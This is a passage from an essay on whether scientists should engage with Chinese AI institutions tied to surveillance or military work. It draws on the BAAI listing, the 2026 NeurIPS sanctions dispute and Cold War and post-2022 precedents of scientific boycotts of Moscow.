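Unlike the legitimation argument, this one does not depend on anyone noticing the association. Gardner insists that complicity requires causation, but he can accept a similar argument because he allows that associating with wrongdoers might be a separate wrong.

It is hard to say what a particular association expresses. Thousands of people attend a large AI conference, and nobody supposes that each of them approves of all the others. Signing a joint statement expresses agreement with its text, while accepting an honorary post at the laboratory would express much more. What a scientist says elsewhere also matters, since she can sign a statement about AI with someone and still tell him that she thinks his surveillance cameras are a disgrace.

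Philosophers who write about "disassociation" ask what a person must do to separate herself from a wrong. *#NotAllMen and #NotMyPresident* (Zheng 2020) reviews their answers. They mostly have in mind members of a group that does wrong, which a visiting scientist is not, but their tests carry over reasonably well. Neither private disapproval nor an empty gesture is enough. Howard McGary accepts public denunciation only from people who can do nothing more, and he also expects them to refuse any further benefit from the wrong. Others consider how much a person gives up by acting. A scientist who condemns the repression in Xinjiang in an interview at home while taking the laboratory's money would fail most of these tests, but she would do much better if she refused the money and raised the subject with her hosts.

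### Are clean hands a selfish concern?

One objection to worrying about taint is that it doesn't help someone under constant police surveillance if a scientist feels untainted. Gardner has some sympathy with the view behind this objection, which is that if torture is bad, everyone has reason to want less of it, and it is squeamish to care more about staying out of it oneself than about how much of it there is. Hill (1991), in *Symbolic protest and calculated silence*, raises a similar charge against people who protest when protest can't work, asking whether they simply want to be, or to look, morally pure. Zheng makes the more practical objection that worrying about disassociation draws attention to which individuals are good or bad and away from changing the system that does the harm.

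Williams answered the charge of self-indulgence in a later essay. When George refuses the job, he may be thinking about what nerve gas does to people rather than about himself. His refusal would be self-indulgent only if his real concern were his own image as a man of principle. Hill also defends symbolic protest, as a way for people to disassociate themselves from an injustice they have no effective means of opposing. But he finds something self-righteous in those who keep announcing that they are not like the wrongdoers.

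Frederick Douglass gave a different kind of answer in 1846, when he toured Britain demanding that the Free Church of Scotland return donations from American slaveholders. *Send Back the Bloodstained Money* interprets his argument as one about judgment rather than purity. On this reading, gifts distort the relationship between giver and receiver, and a church that lives partly on slaveholders' money will find it harder to see slavery clearly. A university department that depends on a police supplier for money or data may likewise stop asking what the supplier sells.

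Douglass's argument is the most persuasive of these because it gives the victims of a wrong a reason to care whether other people keep their hands clean. It also makes a useful distinction, counting against the agreement between MIT and iFlytek because money changed hands, but not against a safety statement that nobody paid for. Still, a scientist who values her invitations to Shanghai might slowly become less willing to offend her hosts.

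### What Uyghurs have asked scientists to do

People subject to the surveillance are better placed than philosophers to say whether foreign scientists' refusals help them. The campaign against apartheid had the advantage of such guidance. Manulak (2024), in *Moral Contamination, Emotion, and the Global Anti-Apartheid Movement*, describes how activists portrayed apartheid as a disease that the world had to isolate. That is the language of taint, but foreigners who stayed away were also doing what the African National Congress, the best-known organisation of the people concerned, had asked for.

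Uyghurs can't form such an organisation in Xinjiang, so the requests come from exiles and their relatives. One concern is data collection. Tahir Imin, a Uyghur academic now living in the United States, told the New York Times that officials had taken his blood and fingerprints, scanned his face and recorded his voice at a supposed health check. When he asked for the results, they told him he had no right to them. Exile groups have pressed companies and governments to stop supplying equipment for such programmes, much as Moreau has pressed journals to stop publishing the research.

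Another concern is that scientists may stay silent about persecuted colleagues. The Uyghur Human Rights Project, an advocacy group in Washington, has documented the detention or disappearance of several hundred Uyghur intellectuals. It has urged universities and scholars abroad to speak up for them and to reconsider their partnerships in China. Rahile Dawut, an anthropologist who worked with many foreign researchers, disappeared in December 2017. Her family learned only in 2023 that she was serving a life sentence. Her daughter, Akida Pulat, has campaigned for her release and asked academics to keep her case in public view.

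These requests fit the contribution test better than they fit the idea of taint. Scientists are being asked not to build or supply the tools, and to use whatever access they have. They are not being asked to avoid all Chinese colleagues. Dawut's career depended on working with foreigners. The economist Ilham Tohti, whom a Chinese court sentenced to life in prison in 2014, had run a website meant to get Uyghurs and Han Chinese talking to each other.

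For a safety researcher, speaking up is the harder request. A researcher who names Dawut from the stage in Shanghai might not be invited back. She could also raise the case in private. A scientist who meets a vice minister or a Politburo member, as Hinton did in 2025, can ask about Dawut directly, while most anthropologists will never meet such an official.

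## Can one engage scientists without engaging their institutions?

In March 2024 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) co-hosted the IDAIS meeting at which Chinese and Western scientists proposed red lines for AI. A year later the US Commerce Department put BAAI on the Entity List over alleged military work. A foreign scientist who believes the allegation may still want to talk to researchers there without helping the academy.

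### The Beijing academy and its listing

The academy, founded in 2018, develops AI models and publishes them for anyone to use. It says it has released about 200 models and that people have downloaded them roughly 600 million times. Chen reports in *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI* that the academy calls itself non-governmental and non-profit. But *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a report on which Chinese bodies could work with foreign AI safety institutes, describes it as "government-backed" and ranks it among the most promising of these bodies. Premier Li Qiang visited the academy two days after the IDAIS meeting ended, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

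The academy lent its name to the meeting and also participated in it. Its founding chairman, HongJiang Zhang, and its current one, Huang Tiejun, took part alongside Bengio, Hinton and Yao, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). On the second day the scientists met senior officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI. Foreign organisers would probably have struggled to arrange that without a well-connected Chinese partner.

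The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), accused the academy of seeking American products to support China's military modernisation, and of developing AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes". It made the same accusations against Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, which has an address on the same floor of the same building. Because the two are accused in the same sentences, it is unclear whether the bureau believes each one developed models, chips or both. The bureau did not mention surveillance.

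The academy said it was shocked by a decision "without any factual basis" and asked Washington to withdraw it, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. It also said it had actively engaged in international dialogues on AI safety, Cheng (2025) reported in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, a China Daily article. This is the clearest case so far of a listed institution citing safety dialogues as evidence of its good conduct, and it supports the second premise of the legitimation argument. The most important audience was the committee that decides who is listed, whose members come from several departments. The committee can add a body by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so citing the dialogues had little chance of changing the result.

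Because of the listing, officials will normally refuse a licence to supply the academy with US-controlled technology, but foreign scientists may still sign statements with its researchers. The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business, predicted that the listing would make it harder for countries to work together on AI risks.

Later IDAIS meetings had other partners, but the listing may not be the reason, since the series seems to change partners whenever it changes cities. The organisers' *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* names the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, as the partner in Venice, and that meeting took place six months before the listing. The Shanghai AI Laboratory was a partner in Shanghai, and Tsinghua IIIS names an Oxford research initiative as co-host in London.

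Foreign governments would find the academy harder to avoid because, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, it helped found China's network of AI safety institutes. The network launched in February 2025, the month before the listing. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its emergence a pivotal moment for China's governance of advanced AI.

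### The NeurIPS dispute, 23 to 27 March 2026

A Californian foundation runs NeurIPS, so the conference must obey American sanctions law. On 23 March 2026 the foundation published an author handbook with a new clause, which *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026) reproduces. The foundation wrote that American law forbade the conference to provide services, including peer review and publishing, to "individuals representing sanctioned institutions". NeurIPS would therefore accept no papers from those institutions.

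The clause linked to a Treasury search tool that covers the SDN list and several milder ones. Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC are on one of the milder lists, which only stops Americans from trading their securities. The tool also includes the face-recognition firms Megvii and CloudWalk, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), and the ban appeared to extend to their collaborators. A student at an unlisted university could have had a paper barred because one co-author worked at Megvii.

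The clause also mentioned "trade restrictions", which the Commerce Department administers through separate lists. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) named Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology among institutions under some kind of American sanction. Neither is on the SDN list, but their researchers could not easily tell whether they were allowed to submit.

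On Wednesday the China Computer Federation, the country's main professional computing society, called on all Chinese computer scientists to stop reviewing for NeurIPS or submitting papers to it. Guangming Daily, a Communist Party newspaper, reported that the federation also threatened to drop NeurIPS from its catalogue of recommended conferences.

By Thursday individual researchers were pulling out. Two at Tencent, Tu Zhaopeng and Chang Heng, declined senior roles, and Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois declined to review for the first time since 2020, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore also refused to review. In a post quoted in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*, she said she had no tie to any listed institution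 or sanctioned country, but that the policy unfairly harmed researchers. The same day the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest body for scientists and engineers, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange (Tang, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, 2026).

On Friday CAST stopped paying for scholars to attend NeurIPS. In its *Statement* (2026), CAST added that papers accepted by NeurIPS that year would no longer count as representative achievements in applications for CAST projects, though it would still recognise their influence if Chinese societies had evaluated them fairly. Baptista, a Reuters reporter, writes that NeurIPS reversed its policy soon afterwards.

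NeurIPS (2026) apologised for linking to a tool that covered much more than the law required, and blamed a miscommunication with its legal team. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* now bars only Specially Designated Nationals and anyone the conference reasonably believes "represents or is affiliated with" one. Huawei's researchers could submit again. The corrected text still wrongly places the Treasury's sanctions office in the State Department.

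The boycott probably sped up the correction, but it may not have caused it. Researchers outside China had objected too, and the law had never required the broader ban. But NeurIPS had good reason to worry about losing Chinese authors. In 2025 China overtook the United States in papers presented there, and Tsinghua replaced Google as the top contributor, The Wire China reported.

CAST kept its measures after the apology. A Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit papers because they feared it would seem "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. Others stayed involved, and the organising committee for the conference, which opens in Sydney on 6 December, includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group. CAST's measures penalised Chinese researchers for a decision by a conference they didn't run, while the original American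 rule would have penalised researchers for where they worked.

### IEEE and the Huawei reviewers

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society and publisher based in New York, had made a similar mistake in 2019. The Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 affiliates on the Entity List that May, and within a week IEEE barred their employees from editing or reviewing its papers. The China Computer Federation suspended cooperation with IEEE's publications division, according to SiliconIndia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers*.

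IEEE lifted the restriction on 2 June, 11 days after issuing it. Moura (2019) told members in *A message from the IEEE President* that the society had acted quickly to protect volunteers from legal penalties, then asked the US government what the rules covered. The government replied that export controls did not apply to IEEE's publishing, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process*. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born neuroscientist at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS could at least have disclosed whether it had asked for exemptions.

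| Rule | Whom it restricted | What a Huawei researcher could not do |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE, 22 May 2019 | Employees of Huawei and its listed affiliates | Edit or review papers |
| IEEE, 2 June 2019 | Nobody, in open meetings and publishing | Nothing in public, but private discussions might need legal advice |
| NeurIPS, 23 March 2026 | People representing institutions in the Treasury's search tool | Submit a paper |
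| NeurIPS, 27 March 2026 | SDNs, and anyone representing or affiliated with one | Nothing, because Huawei is not an SDN |

IEEE's revised guidance helps explain how the Entity List treats individuals. IEEE (2019) allowed an employee of a listed company to speak at open conferences, review papers, vote in leadership meetings and have an IEEE coffee mug shipped to a home address. But it told members to consult their own lawyers about private discussions with such an employee.

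American export law doesn't fully separate scientists from their employers. If an engineer at a company on an export-control list learns something in private, the law treats the company as having received it. What she hears at an open conference is exempt because anyone interested could have heard it. A closed AI safety meeting therefore carries more legal risk if a participant works for a listed organisation. A public conference avoids most of that risk but gives state media more to publicise, including the photographs critics object to.

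The SDN list ties people to institutions more tightly. Machine Heart's *ICLR Retracts Oral Acceptance Over Sanctions* describes a paper that ICLR chose for a talk, then rejected after the organisers noticed that its authors had named a Russian institute on the SDN list as the place where they did the work. The account rests on a social media post, so some details may be wrong. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, also used affiliation as its criterion when it ended cooperation with Russian institutes.

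The Entity List can include individuals as well as organisations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). Engaging a listed scientist through a different institution would not avoid the listing.

### The case for separating people from institutions

Scientists don't choose where they are born, and Chinese scientists can't vote on who governs their country. Few have any say over what other laboratories at their university sell to the police. Some may be quiet critics of the government, and a boycott would hurt them at least as much as it hurt the government's supporters. It might hurt them more, because foreign colleagues can help a critic build a reputation, and perhaps find a job, that doesn't depend on officials at home.

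Suspicion of institutions also risks becoming suspicion of a nationality. The first Trump administration's China Initiative set out to fight economic espionage but ended up mainly targeting scholars of Chinese heritage. Mengye Ren of New York University, who was NeurIPS's communications chair in 2025, told The Wire China that American researchers now worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. A computer scientist at a leading US public university said he could hardly find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University any more.

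These are very good reasons not to exclude people for being Chinese, but less persuasive reasons not to exclude them for their employer, because a researcher talented enough to work at a leading laboratory can often work elsewhere. But she may have joined before the laboratory took on military or police work, or may not know about it. Her responsibility depends on what she contributes, which is also how philosophers of complicity would judge foreign co-authors.

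But even if a scientist is blameless, her employer may still gain from her invitation. Showing that it doesn't is the harder part of the argument, and there are three difficulties with it.

### What the institution gains anyway

A scientist's affiliation is part of the reason people listen. Organisers invite Xue Lan partly because he is a senior professor at Tsinghua, and reporters name the university whenever they quote him. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a web page that lists IDAIS signatories, lists Zeng Yi with two posts at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and one on a UN advisory body, but Fu Ying with none. Readers who don't already know that she was a vice foreign minister won't learn it there.

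In some countries a scientist also needs permission to take part. Chinese universities commonly require staff to get approval before travelling abroad, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* mentions a reported exit ban on two executives of the start-up Manus, but they were involved in a disputed takeover, so their case is weak evidence of how scientists who want to speak at a conference are treated.

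Officials who approve a scientist's travel don't necessarily write the speech, but they do affect who comes, because a known critic is less likely to get approval. An organiser who wants to support quiet critics can't easily find out whether any are in the room, and asking in front of colleagues could put them in danger. CAST's treatment of NeurIPS papers is a milder form of control. It gave researchers a reason to wonder how submitting would affect their careers, without forbidding anyone to submit.

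The third difficulty is that one person may hold several posts, some of them close to the state. In March 2026 Zeng chaired a symposium in Beijing on the risks of advanced AI, as co-chair of an AI committee of the World Internet Conference (2026). That organisation grew out of an annual event run by China's internet regulator. The Beijing institute Zeng heads helped organise the programme. Anyone who invites him as a researcher is inevitably inviting an adviser as well.

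Organisers of dialogues between scientists usually want to influence governments. When the organisers of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) announced their Venice statement, they included a comment that many governments, including China's, had drawn on IDAIS statements when making policy. They can't use that influence as a reason to take the dialogues seriously and also insist that the guests are only private individuals.

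### Rules that would keep the two apart

Signing "in a personal capacity" is the simplest rule, and it fits a track II dialogue. It makes clear that the institution hasn't adopted the statement, which should stop an honest press office from claiming otherwise. A Western professor loses almost nothing by adding the phrase, but a Chinese professor may lose some protection, because she can't say that her university stood behind the text if it annoys a ministry. Officials at home may also ignore the phrase and hold her employer responsible.

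Omitting affiliations would go further. A Turing Award winner would lose very little, but a younger researcher would lose the credential that persuades strangers to read on, and her university might not credit her for the work. It would also hide the information critics most want. If a signatory works for a company that sells cameras to the police, readers are better off seeing the company's name, even if the listing benefits the company.

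The rule wouldn't work for research papers in any case. NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to declare all their affiliations, including part-time consulting, to avoid conflicts of interest among reviewers. If an author's profile is incomplete, the paper may be rejected without review. Researchers at an SDN-listed institute would obviously be tempted to leave out that affiliation, but doing so could get them and their co-authors into worse trouble.

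Screening laboratories instead of whole universities better addresses the original worry. An organiser would ask what the laboratory works on, who pays for it and who uses the results, and would check its papers, patents and public contracts. A Tsinghua researcher who studies how to test models would not have to answer for a face-recognition project in another department. She would still have to answer questions about her own group, and she might be unable to discuss a secret contract or might not know about it. A doctoral student could also lose an invitation because of a supervisor's customers.

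The main problem with screening scientists' laboratories is the amount of work. MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, cites a database count of 64,325 AI publications co-written by Chinese and American researchers between 2010 and 2021. That is more than 5,000 a year, nearly three times the British-American total, and no university office could look closely at every laboratory involved. A dialogue with 30 signatories could check their laboratories in a few weeks. Even careful screening might have missed the alleged problem at BAAI, since defence work is often secret and American officials published no evidence.

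Another option is to judge the work instead of the author. NeurIPS already does this to some extent. Its code of ethics says that surveillance should not be used to predict race, and it strongly discourages research that could deny people their privacy. That code ought to count against a paper on sorting faces by ethnicity even if its authors work at an unlisted European university, but not against a Huawei paper on training models more cheaply. This is the fairest rule for scientists who do harmless work at a bad institution. It is less useful for joint statements, because their content may be unobjectionable no matter who signs them.

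The most practical approach for a dialogue is probably to screen laboratories, print affiliations with a note that participants speak for themselves, and avoid making a listed institution a partner. BAAI's researchers could then attend as guests, without the academy's logo on the programme or its chairman opening the event. The academy would have less to boast about, though it could still publicize their attendance. The researchers would find it harder to get permission to attend, because a director who gets no credit for a meeting has less reason to approve the trip.

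## What happened when scientists cut ties with Moscow, in 1980 and after 2022?

Western scientists have twice tried to shun Russian institutions while keeping in touch with individual Russians, first in 1980, after the Soviet government sent the physicist Andrei Sakharov into internal exile, and again after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Both breaks lasted long enough to show what was lost and who was hurt. The underlying dispute began earlier, over a series of unofficial meetings much like IDAIS.

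### Pugwash and the charge of propaganda

In July 1957 scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss the danger of nuclear war. They went on meeting elsewhere under the village's name. Cyrus Eaton, a rich industrialist who was openly friendly to Moscow, paid for the early conferences.

The US Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee attacked Pugwash in a staff analysis that Senator Thomas Dodd released in 1961. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reprinted the analysis's 15 conclusions in a newsletter, and they contain most of the argument that engagement legitimizes rival governments. The subcommittee's staff wrote that the Soviet delegates were disciplined Party representatives with long political experience, while the Americans came as private individuals who did not understand whom they were dealing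 with. According to the staff, Moscow used the meetings to discredit American nuclear policy and win respect for its own. The staff also complained that Pugwash had opened doors to delegations from Communist countries that Washington did not recognise.

Soviet archives support much of this. *Party, Peers, Publicity* (Lüscher 2020) describes how the Party's Central Committee ordered a press campaign about the first conference to show that scientific opinion agreed with Soviet foreign policy. The Soviet delegates to the second conference, in 1958, carried twelve pages of instructions. Before the third, they had orders to use it for "propaganda of the achievements of Soviet science and technics".

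But Soviet delegates also took ideas back to Moscow. At the second Pugwash conference, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born American physicist, suggested unofficial disarmament talks between small groups from the two countries. The leader of the Soviet delegation took the proposal to Nikita Khrushchev, and the Party leadership approved it within weeks, though the talks did not take place that year. Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser, later wrote that his Pugwash contacts were very important to his work for a nuclear test ban. The superpowers signed one in August 1963. Wiesner was describing his own achievement more than twenty years later, and the Cuban missile crisis surely gave both leaders a stronger motive, but he had still learned something useful from delegates who were under orders.

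The American scientists gave their fullest reply in 1964, after a conference in Czechoslovakia. A press release reported that one working group unanimously opposed an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's ambassador at large for Soviet affairs, complained that this served Soviet propaganda. Rubinson (2020) quotes the scientists' answers in *American Scientists in "Communist Conclaves"*. Frank Long of Cornell admitted that the text was "rather hard on the American position". Bentley Glass, one of the American organisers, said that the Russians had not twisted anyone's views and that Washington was overestimating how many Americans wanted the force. Glass had a good point, because a statement can suit a rival government and still be its signers' honest opinion.

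The organisers were quicker to deal with Eaton. According to *Patronage Impossible*, they announced in 1960 that he would fund no more events and could attend only as a guest. Seven years later they were short of money and asked him for $10,000.

Dodd's report had little immediate effect, but by 1964 President Johnson was avoiding association with Pugwash. His staff refused to send the conference the usual greeting, and a State Department official cited criticism in Congress and the coming election. The charge of helping Moscow therefore reduced the scientists' influence in Washington, which was the main thing they had to offer. Nobody seems to have measured whether Pugwash made anyone think better of the Soviet Union. Soviet hawks accused Pugwash of serving Western imperialism, according to ISSF, a forum for historians of international security.

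### The moratorium for Orlov, Shcharansky and Sakharov

In 1973 the Soviet physicist Yuri Orlov wrote to Leonid Brezhnev that isolation from Western colleagues was one cause of their country's intellectual backwardness (National Security Archive, *Remembering Professor Yuri Orlov*, 2020). Four years later the authorities arrested him for monitoring Soviet compliance with the Helsinki accords on human rights. They also arrested Anatoly Shcharansky, a computer specialist who campaigned for Jewish emigration. Physicists in Berkeley responded by threatening the Soviet Union with more of the isolation Orlov had criticized.

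Their group, later called Scientists for Sakharov, Orlov and Shcharansky (SOS), asked individuals to sign a pledge. Most signers promised to "withhold all personal cooperation with the Soviet Union" until Orlov and Shcharansky were free, according to JTA's *2400 U.S. Scientists Warn USSR*, though some kept the right to join existing exchange programmes. Berkeley Lab's *Morris (Moishe) Pripstein*, a profile of the group's chairman, reports that the group grew from 500 scientists to 2,400 after Shcharansky's trial in 1978, and to about 8,000 in 44 countries after Sakharov's exile.

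The Soviet leadership noticed the pledge. The Hoover Institution's *Scientists For Sakharov, Orlov and Shcharansky records* describes an attack on it in Pravda, which the Central Committee's Secretariat commissioned while Mikhail Gorbachev was a member. By the end of 1986 all three men were free, and SOS disbanded, as it had promised.

It is much harder to say whether the pledge freed them. The Hoover Institution reports that the three men and other dissidents credited SOS with contributing to their freedom, and they were better placed than most to judge. But Moscow released Shcharansky and Orlov in prisoner exchanges, and Orlov's also involved an American journalist and an accused Soviet spy. Gorbachev, who was seeking better relations with the West, let Sakharov return to Moscow that December. By then the moratorium had run for years under three earlier leaders without freeing anyone. Perhaps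 its main effect was to keep the prisoners famous, so that a leader who wanted Western goodwill knew whom to release.

### The National Academy's six-month suspension

Sakharov had been a foreign associate of the US National Academy of Sciences since 1973. After Soviet authorities exiled him to the closed city of Gorky in January 1980, the academy's council voted 10 to 3 to suspend joint symposia, seminars and workshops with the Soviet Academy for six months. Nature's *Hamburg forum a success* (1980) reports that the first meeting affected was one in Arizona on laser beams and matter that would have brought together 20 Americans and 15 Soviet scientists. Three more meetings were at risk. The council left individual contacts to each scientist's conscience.

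This was a mild measure, and some of the three who voted against it apparently wanted a tougher one. It is also hard to separate from the American government's actions. Washington had already postponed high-level exchanges because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and that March Physics Today reported that a steady flow of scientific contact had shrunk to a trickle. In The Harvard Crimson's *Scientific Dissent*, a State Department official said that the Soviets expected a strong response from the government but took protests from scientists more seriously. That may be true, but Sakharov stayed in Gorky for almost seven years.

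FAS argued that year that some scientists should go to Moscow and complain while others refused to go. Scientists took a similar approach in Hamburg, where researchers from countries that had signed the Helsinki accords spent two weeks discussing cooperation. The American delegate raised Sakharov's case there. The final statement left out his name but called respect for human rights one of the foundations of scientific cooperation, and the Soviet delegation stayed to the end. The statement did not visibly help Sakharov either, but it gave later visitors a text to quote to their hosts.

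### What Sakharov asked for

The best evidence of Sakharov's wishes is a letter that he and Naum Meiman, another dissident scientist, smuggled to Berkeley within weeks of the 2,400 pledges. Sessler (1995), in *Physicists and the Eternal Struggle for Human Rights*, says that they wrote on behalf of many dissidents and strongly praised the moratorium. Sessler helped found SOS, so he is not a neutral source. But the letter counters the common objection that boycotts abandon the people they are meant to help.

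Sakharov, who had helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in a 1983 open letter to the American physicist Sidney Drell that talks on nuclear disarmament should continue through bad periods as well as good ones. He saw no conflict between refusing a laser symposium and negotiating about warheads.

SOS was less rigid in practice than its pledge. In 1984, when Soviet authorities would not let Sakharov's wife, Elena Bonner, travel to the West for medical treatment, the group recruited 55 Western scientists who offered to stay in the Soviet Union as a guarantee that she was going only for her health.

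### The psychiatrists who left before a vote

Soviet authorities were confining dissidents in mental hospitals, often with a diagnosis of "sluggish schizophrenia" that few Western psychiatrists accepted. Because of Soviet psychiatrists' part in this, several national societies wanted the World Psychiatric Association to expel or suspend the Soviet society at its 1983 congress in Vienna. The Soviet society resigned a few months before the congress, so the vote never took place.

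The association readmitted it in Athens in October 1989, after Soviet delegates acknowledged before the congress that their country had abused psychiatry for political reasons. The terms also included a visit by outside psychiatrists and a new vote on suspension if the abuse continued.

By then Moscow had released many of the patients, moved the special hospitals from the interior ministry to the health ministry and let American psychiatrists examine some of the people it had confined. Gorbachev's reforms explain much of this and would probably have reached the hospitals eventually. But the pressure is more directly linked to the result here than in the other Soviet cases, because the delegates wanted to be readmitted and publicly said what their colleagues required them to say.

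### The freeze of February 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The next day, the alliance of Germany's main research organisations recommended freezing cooperation with Russian state institutions, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended its programme with Skoltech, the technical university near Moscow it had helped found in 2011. MIT expressed respect for its Russian colleagues as it left. The US Treasury put sanctions on Skoltech that August, which made the decision a legal obligation as well.

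Orlova (2026) reports in *Transformation of Science and Education in Russia under Sanctions 2022–2026* that Germany shut down its telescope on a joint space observatory, the European Union stopped paying Russian partners in its research programmes, and mathematicians cancelled the congress they had planned to hold in St Petersburg. Skoltech also received 22 termination notices from Western partners in 2022.

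In early March the Russian Union of Rectors published a letter from university heads supporting the war. Orlova, who runs T-invariant, a news site for Russian scientists at home and abroad, thinks the letter confirmed what foreign critics had been saying about the universities. The European University Association suspended the 12 Russian members whose rectors had signed it. But in February more than 9,000 Russian scientists had signed an open letter against the invasion. The heads of many institutions now publicly disagreed with a good part of their staff, which gave foreigners a strong reason to treat the two groups differently.

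After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the *Journal of Molecular Structure* appears to have been the only journal that openly banned authors with Russian affiliations, according to Science|Business' *Russian researchers disappear from academic conferences as isolation bites* (2023). European governments ended official projects but did not forbid scientists to work with Russian friends.

### CERN's rule by affiliation

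Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN, near Geneva. The ties were old, and one CERN detector contains brass from more than a million Soviet naval shell casings that Russian partners melted down after the Cold War.

CERN's council, which represents its member states, suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022 and barred new projects with Russian institutions. In spring 2023, the experiments stopped naming Russian institutes in their author lists. In December 2023, the council decided not to renew its cooperation agreement with Russia, which expired on 30 November 2024. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* cites a report that Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained.

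The rule depended on a scientist's employer, not nationality. A Russian citizen employed by a German university could stay, but someone who still worked for a Moscow institute lost access to the laboratory and, in many cases, a visa. CERN had almost three years to soften the rule's effects. It identified a few dozen people who could not or would not return to Russia, including some who had signed statements against the government. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that about 90 scientists found posts in Europe or the United States and could continue. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to the data for a year to finish their theses.

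After the break, CERN and its partners also had to replace the 2.3 million Swiss francs a year that Russia had contributed to running costs, and equipment worth 50 million francs that it had promised for an upgrade.

The council made one large exception, for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, north of Moscow. The institute is formally an international organisation with 16 member countries and has its own agreement with CERN. In June 2024, 13 of CERN's 23 member states reportedly voted to end that agreement, short of the two-thirds majority needed. CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR* states that restrictions from 2022 remain in force. Scientists from Dubna who were already involved can carry on, but can't start new joint projects or bring in new colleagues.

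Physicists argued bitterly about the exception. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian who works on one of the main detectors, pointed out that Russia supplies nearly 80 per cent of the Dubna institute's budget and 93 per cent of its staff. If those figures are right, the institute is formally international but mostly Russian in practice. Hryn'ova also found that it collaborates with at least 78 Russian institutes under sanctions for acquiring, or trying to acquire, items for the military.

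Hannes Jung, a retired German particle physicist, wanted scientific ties to continue and helped found a group, Science4Peace, to campaign for them. A summer school run by the two laboratories had inspired Sasha Glazov, who grew up in Dubna and works in Hamburg. He worried that young Russians without such opportunities might turn to China or military research. Gerson Sher, who spent half a century promoting American cooperation with Soviet and post-Soviet scientists, still supported the break. He said that this, unlike the Cold War, was "a hot war".

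Moscow then narrowed the exception from its side. Mikhail Kovalchuk, an ally of Vladimir Putin, heads the Kurchatov Institute, which employed many of the Russians at CERN. He forbade his staff to take a second affiliation in Dubna to return to CERN, and called the return of Russian specialists from Geneva "basically a gift".

### How much did Russian science lose?

The clearest fall is in conference papers. Science|Business counted about 35,000 papers with at least one Russia-based author in 2021, about 20,000 in 2022 and 10,597 in 2023 by mid-November. In one large series of physics proceedings, the number fell from nearly 6,000 to 1,023 within a year. The number of conference papers had grown very fast in the preceding years, so the starting point was unusually high.

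Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Is collaboration with Russia really declining?*, found that the number of Russian papers in journals indexed by the Web of Science also fell by almost half, from 6,265 in January 2022 to 3,282 two years later.

Zhang and colleagues disagree with Clarivate, which owns the index, about what this means for cooperation. Reports based on Clarivate's figures described a collapse, because the number of Russian papers with a foreign co-author had roughly halved. Zhang and colleagues reply that papers without a foreign co-author had fallen about as fast. The share of Russian papers with a foreign co-author ranged from 37 to 47 per cent during 2022 and was still around 40 per cent two years later. They conclude that the main causes of the decline were domestic, such as cuts, repression and the loss of leading researchers.

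Their figures are useful but don't quite support the conclusion. A laboratory that cannot buy reagents because of sanctions may stop publishing altogether, with or without foreign co-authors. Its missing papers would lower the total but leave the foreign share about the same. Papers also take a year or more to appear, so many published in 2023 report work that began before the invasion.

The figures for individual countries also appear to conflict. Clarivate found that the proportion of Russian papers with an American co-author fell from 10.1 to 6.7 per cent, and with a German one from 10 to 5.4 per cent. Zhang and colleagues adjust for how much each country collaborates with everyone else, and on that measure Russia's link with the United States is stable and its link with Germany only slightly weaker. Part of the fall in the raw percentages comes from China's growing share of collaboration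 everywhere. The adjusted measure is better for judging whether Americans turned away from Russians in particular, but the raw percentages are closer to what Russian scientists would notice.

### The turn to China, and who left

China became Russia's largest research partner in 2023, mostly because Russia's work with Germany and the United States shrank. Science|Business counted 3,280 joint Russian-Chinese papers that year, down from 3,538 the year before. Orlova reports that China's share of joint publications had reached 22 per cent by 2026. Moscow State University alone has signed more than 80 agreements on joint projects with Chinese partners since the war began.

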